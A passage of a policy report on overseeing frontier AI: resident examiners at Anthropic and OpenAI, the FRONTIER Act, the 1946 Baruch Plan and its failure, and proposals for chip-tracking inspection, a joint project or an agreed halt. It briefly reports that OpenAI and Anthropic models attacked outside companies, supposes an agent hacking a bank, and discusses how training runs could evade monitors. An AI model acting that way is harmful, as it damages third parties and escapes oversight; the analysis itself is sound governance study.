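|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within the scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

Anthropic's terms look better than those of METR's earlier study of the company, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but much depends on what counts as "narrow". OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, but a problem could fall outside all the agreed scopes. At either company, permanent examiners could notice things that a visitor would miss, such as a monitoring system that engineers had quietly switched off to finish a project.

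The comparison with banks makes oversight of both companies look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for regulators who have a legal right to be there and can order a bank to change what it does. They usually keep their findings confidential. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them, and they can publish their concerns but cannot order the company to do anything. Publication puts pressure on a company, but it takes time, and there may be little time to act while a model is in training.

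Legal authority is not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 outstanding warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An examiner at an AI company who could see every training run would have the same problem if nobody had to act on the examiner's warnings.

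*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, would make resident examiners compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would go some way towards this by requiring developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation. Its staff could see unredacted records at any time. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could then issue an emergency order.

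The weakness is that each developer would choose its own verifier. Accountants and credit-rating agencies have long had trouble being strict with clients who can take their business elsewhere. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. A regulator could reduce the problem further by assigning verifiers to companies. That would be difficult at first, because few organisations have the necessary skills, and one of them, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

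### What the public wants

Americans seem readier for strong measures than Congress is. Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll from September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity" and half said companies should pause development. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but his bill was one of those without a timetable. Support for a pause doesn't show how people would feel about losing a product they used or about China continuing development.

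Many Americans want AI regulated but doubt that the government can do it well. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. The survey predates the events of 2026 and did not ask about shutdown orders or nationalisation. People with those views might accept a shutdown law that required published reasons and outside examiners, but they would have as much reason to distrust officials with sole power to shut a system down as a company with that power.

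## Shared international control: the Baruch Plan of 1946 and its AI successors

A national shutdown law cannot stop a developer in another country. Governments could instead control a dangerous technology together, as the United States proposed in June 1946, ten months after it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It was then the only country with the bomb and offered to give it up.

### An authority that would own the dangerous parts

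In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how countries might control atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that a treaty banning atomic bombs and enforced by inspectors would not work. Many of the steps in making a bomb from uranium ore are also steps in producing power, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. They would also have to know as much as the plant's operators, because they could not search for a kind of plant they did not know existed. A single uranium enrichment plant might need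 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job.

They proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do less dangerous work themselves, such as running power stations on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. This treatment is not technically possible, though experts at the time thought it was. Enforcement would become much simpler because any government enriching uranium would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out its reasons. The Authority would also do its own research, which would attract better staff and teach them what to look for.

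The plan relied on uranium being necessary to make a bomb. Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if bombs could have been made from clay or iron.

The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would take this as a warning and would have plants of their own to fall back on. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the consultants did not say when. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position because its existing plants would be on American soil.

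### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the 12-country United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Baruch changed the plan before presenting it, leaving most mining and refining to private industry under the Authority's inspection and adding punishment for countries that broke the rules. Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls the addition of punishment a much bigger step than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

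Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto a punishment. In his speech of June 14, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch insisted that no country that broke the agreement should be able to veto its own punishment. He said a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only once the system of control was working.

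Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. Acheson and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought it was pointless, since if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the UN had voted.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months and pass laws against violations within six months. The great powers would keep their vetoes. At the end of July, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

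The two sides moved closer that autumn. A physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway describes these events in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using Stalin's cables. By December Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

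On December 30 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. On the same day Gromyko again demanded an early ban on the weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a complete system of control. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) was therefore too optimistic in calling the veto the only major disagreement left. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history (OSTI), describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

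### Who goes first?

The two governments disagreed about the order of events for a reason that would apply to almost any such agreement. Suppose country A has ten bombs, and country B has none but has mines and laboratories that A cannot locate. Both would prefer that A destroy its bombs and B let inspectors in.

If B admits the inspectors first, A learns B's secrets, including which sites to target, and can then decide to keep its bombs. If A destroys its bombs first, B can turn the inspectors away and finish its own bomb while A has none.

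Suppose the agreement is worth 10 points more to each country than an arms race, and the country that goes first loses 30 points if the other backs out. If *p* is the probability that the other country keeps its word, going first makes sense only when 10*p* is greater than 30(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 75%. In 1946 neither government trusted the other nearly that much, so both could have preferred the agreement and still refused to go first.

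One remedy is to make the exchange in small steps. If A and B could divide it into ten equal parts, neither would ever be more than one part ahead, so a country that was cheated would lose 3 points instead of 30. Each would then need only about 23% confidence in the other.

The stages of the American plan were far from equal. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both immediately, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey of Soviet resources among Baruch's changes, but the problem predated him, since the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already made raw materials the Authority's first job.

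Secrets are also hard to trade evenly, because a country can rebuild a bomb it has destroyed but cannot make a rival forget where its laboratories are. An inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to strike the Soviet atomic programme. The Soviet Union had reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured attacking the programme before it could produce a bomb.

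### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about what Baruch wanted. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, discusses the possibility that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Others think he wanted to put his own name on the proposal, limit the damage if the Soviet Union cheated, or protect private industry. The motives of Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and the other consultants are less in doubt, and they seem to have believed that their version could work. By the middle of 1946, however, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating largely for propaganda. The offer was therefore sincere when the consultants drafted it, but probably not during most of the negotiations.

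A more sincere offer might have failed too. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would not have been enough, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as two countries of equal strength. They also cite one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so the case that Stalin would have refused any offer is incomplete.

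The Americans also overestimated how long other countries would need to build a bomb. In 1944 two senior science officials had warned that others could catch up within four years, but many policymakers preferred longer estimates, and one military plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. A government has little reason to make important concessions in the first year if it expects to stay ahead for a decade.

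### Does AI have anything like uranium?

In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (2026), Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, called for governments to control AI as they control nuclear technology. He wrote soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had attacked outside companies. He points out that governments do not let companies own nuclear weapons and that inspectors watch even civilian nuclear work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear material that someone could make into a weapon. Daalder sees no point in asking companies and countries to regulate themselves, because each keeps going in the belief that a less careful rival will win if it stops. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admits that this sounds outlandish.

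Buying one company would not restrain the others. Daalder's account of 1946 is also slightly inaccurate. He says the Baruch Plan failed because it asked the only country with the bomb to give up its advantage, but that country, the United States, proposed the plan and would have given up its advantage last.

A reader commenting on the essay raises the more serious objection. Nuclear control worked because bombs need rare material and large, visible factories, whereas copies of powerful AI models are already in circulation. A thief can also copy stolen model weights without limit, unlike enriched uranium, which is used up in a bomb.

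This is a strong argument against trying to control finished models, particularly open-weight ones. It is weaker against controlling the next generation of models, because training a leading model still takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but the comparison will become less useful as researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer chips, whereas a bomb always needs a minimum amount of fissile material.

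### Three versions for AI

#### An inspection agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). National regulators would oversee developers, and the agency would check that the regulators were doing their job. A separate treaty would allow only countries whose regulators passed this check to import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a practical reason to join.

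Inspectors would start by giving each chip an identity number in an international register, then follow it from factory to data centre and make random checks. They could then look for undeclared training runs by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with such a run. The inspectors would not learn what it was computing, so companies could keep their trade secrets. The largest data centres would be hard to hide in any case because they use so much power. Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

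A government that wanted to cheat could use smuggled chips or unregistered chips from a domestic factory. It could also split a training run among many ordinary-looking sites, or use a more efficient method to stay below the reporting threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ operations. He accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if either technique became practical. A company might also disguise training as work for customers, since both keep the chips busy. An agency that counted training runs could also miss dangerous uses of a model that was already trained.

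The IAEA, founded in 1957, mainly carries out inspections, which the 1946 consultants thought could not provide security by themselves. It has done better than they expected, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But it did not take bombs away from the countries that already had them, and an AI agency modeled on it would probably let the leading developers keep their systems too.

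#### A joint project

A joint project would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority. An international body would carry out all the largest training runs in its own data centres, and its members would forbid anyone else to carry them out. Inspectors would still have to track chips and large data centres. But if they found a big training run outside the body's data centres, they would know it was illegal without having to judge whether it was safe. Belfield's allied project could not offer this assurance about China, which would be outside it.

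What people learned inside the project would be the hardest thing to police. A researcher could take its best methods home and use them in a secret national programme, which might then need fewer chips than the inspectors were looking for. A member country could also copy the weights. Baruch feared that a country could use a seized plant to make a bomb within a year, but a government that seized a data centre with a working model inside might be able to use the model the same day. Spreading the sites among members, as the consultants wanted in 1946, would therefore be riskier for AI if each site held a complete copy. Splitting the encryption key among the members would protect the weights in storage, but not while the project was running the model.

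#### An agreed halt

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects AI to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommend that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would then use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide ban on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades.

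A government could support the switch without supporting the halt. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt their warnings should want countries to be able to stop together, for example if terrorists began using AI for biological weapons. They compare the halt with three other paths.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
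| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements, made on the assumption that a halt would hold. They concede that a halt would be difficult to set up, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. The medium rating in the last column reflects the great power that a body able to stop AI development everywhere would have.

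Monitoring would again rely mainly on specialised chips. Inspectors would check that known data centres were not training advanced models and would search for unknown ones. Undeclared chips would be a bigger problem than under an inspection agency, because a cheat could gradually overtake everyone who had stopped. Small experiments on better training methods would be almost impossible to find, and each success would reduce the number of chips a hidden project needed. People could also keep running and modifying model weights they had already downloaded. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including which chips to monitor after a halt begins and what governments could control besides chips and security. The switch therefore still needs research before governments could order it.

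One advantage of a halt over nuclear disarmament is that it is easier to reverse. A developer that stops a training run can save its progress and restart quickly if a rival cheats, so it risks less by going first. But it has to discover the cheating in time. American companies lead Chinese ones by months, and an undetected violation could use up that lead. Governments would also argue about when to halt. The leader would want to stop while it was ahead and inspect its rivals first, and the others would want to catch up before agreeing to a halt or inspections.

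### The position in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than any of these proposals. On November 9, 2026, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, clear responsibilities for their developers, and an early-warning system.

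According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. These commitments would not let foreign inspectors count chips or stop a training run.

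The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks by video, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*. China may still be open to some cooperation. In February 2025 it signed a vaguer statement on AI governance at an earlier Paris summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025). But signing a statement of principles is a much smaller commitment than letting inspectors into data centres.

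Opening a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). At the close he asked them to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* says the framework should include shared approaches to testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of the most advanced models. The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the work on the framework will fall to his successor.

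Many countries would struggle to take part in even a modest scheme. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites UN figures that rich countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while the poorest have six. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that governments should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency, and wanted a developer to be held responsible for the damage if its agent hacked a bank in her country. A small state can block a service within its borders but has no power over a data centre abroad.

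President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by the time of the summit. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a country's market. That would give the Call some force without American or Chinese consent, if the market were large enough for companies to care about losing it. The European Union is the obvious candidate, but according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, it had no official representative at the Paris talks.
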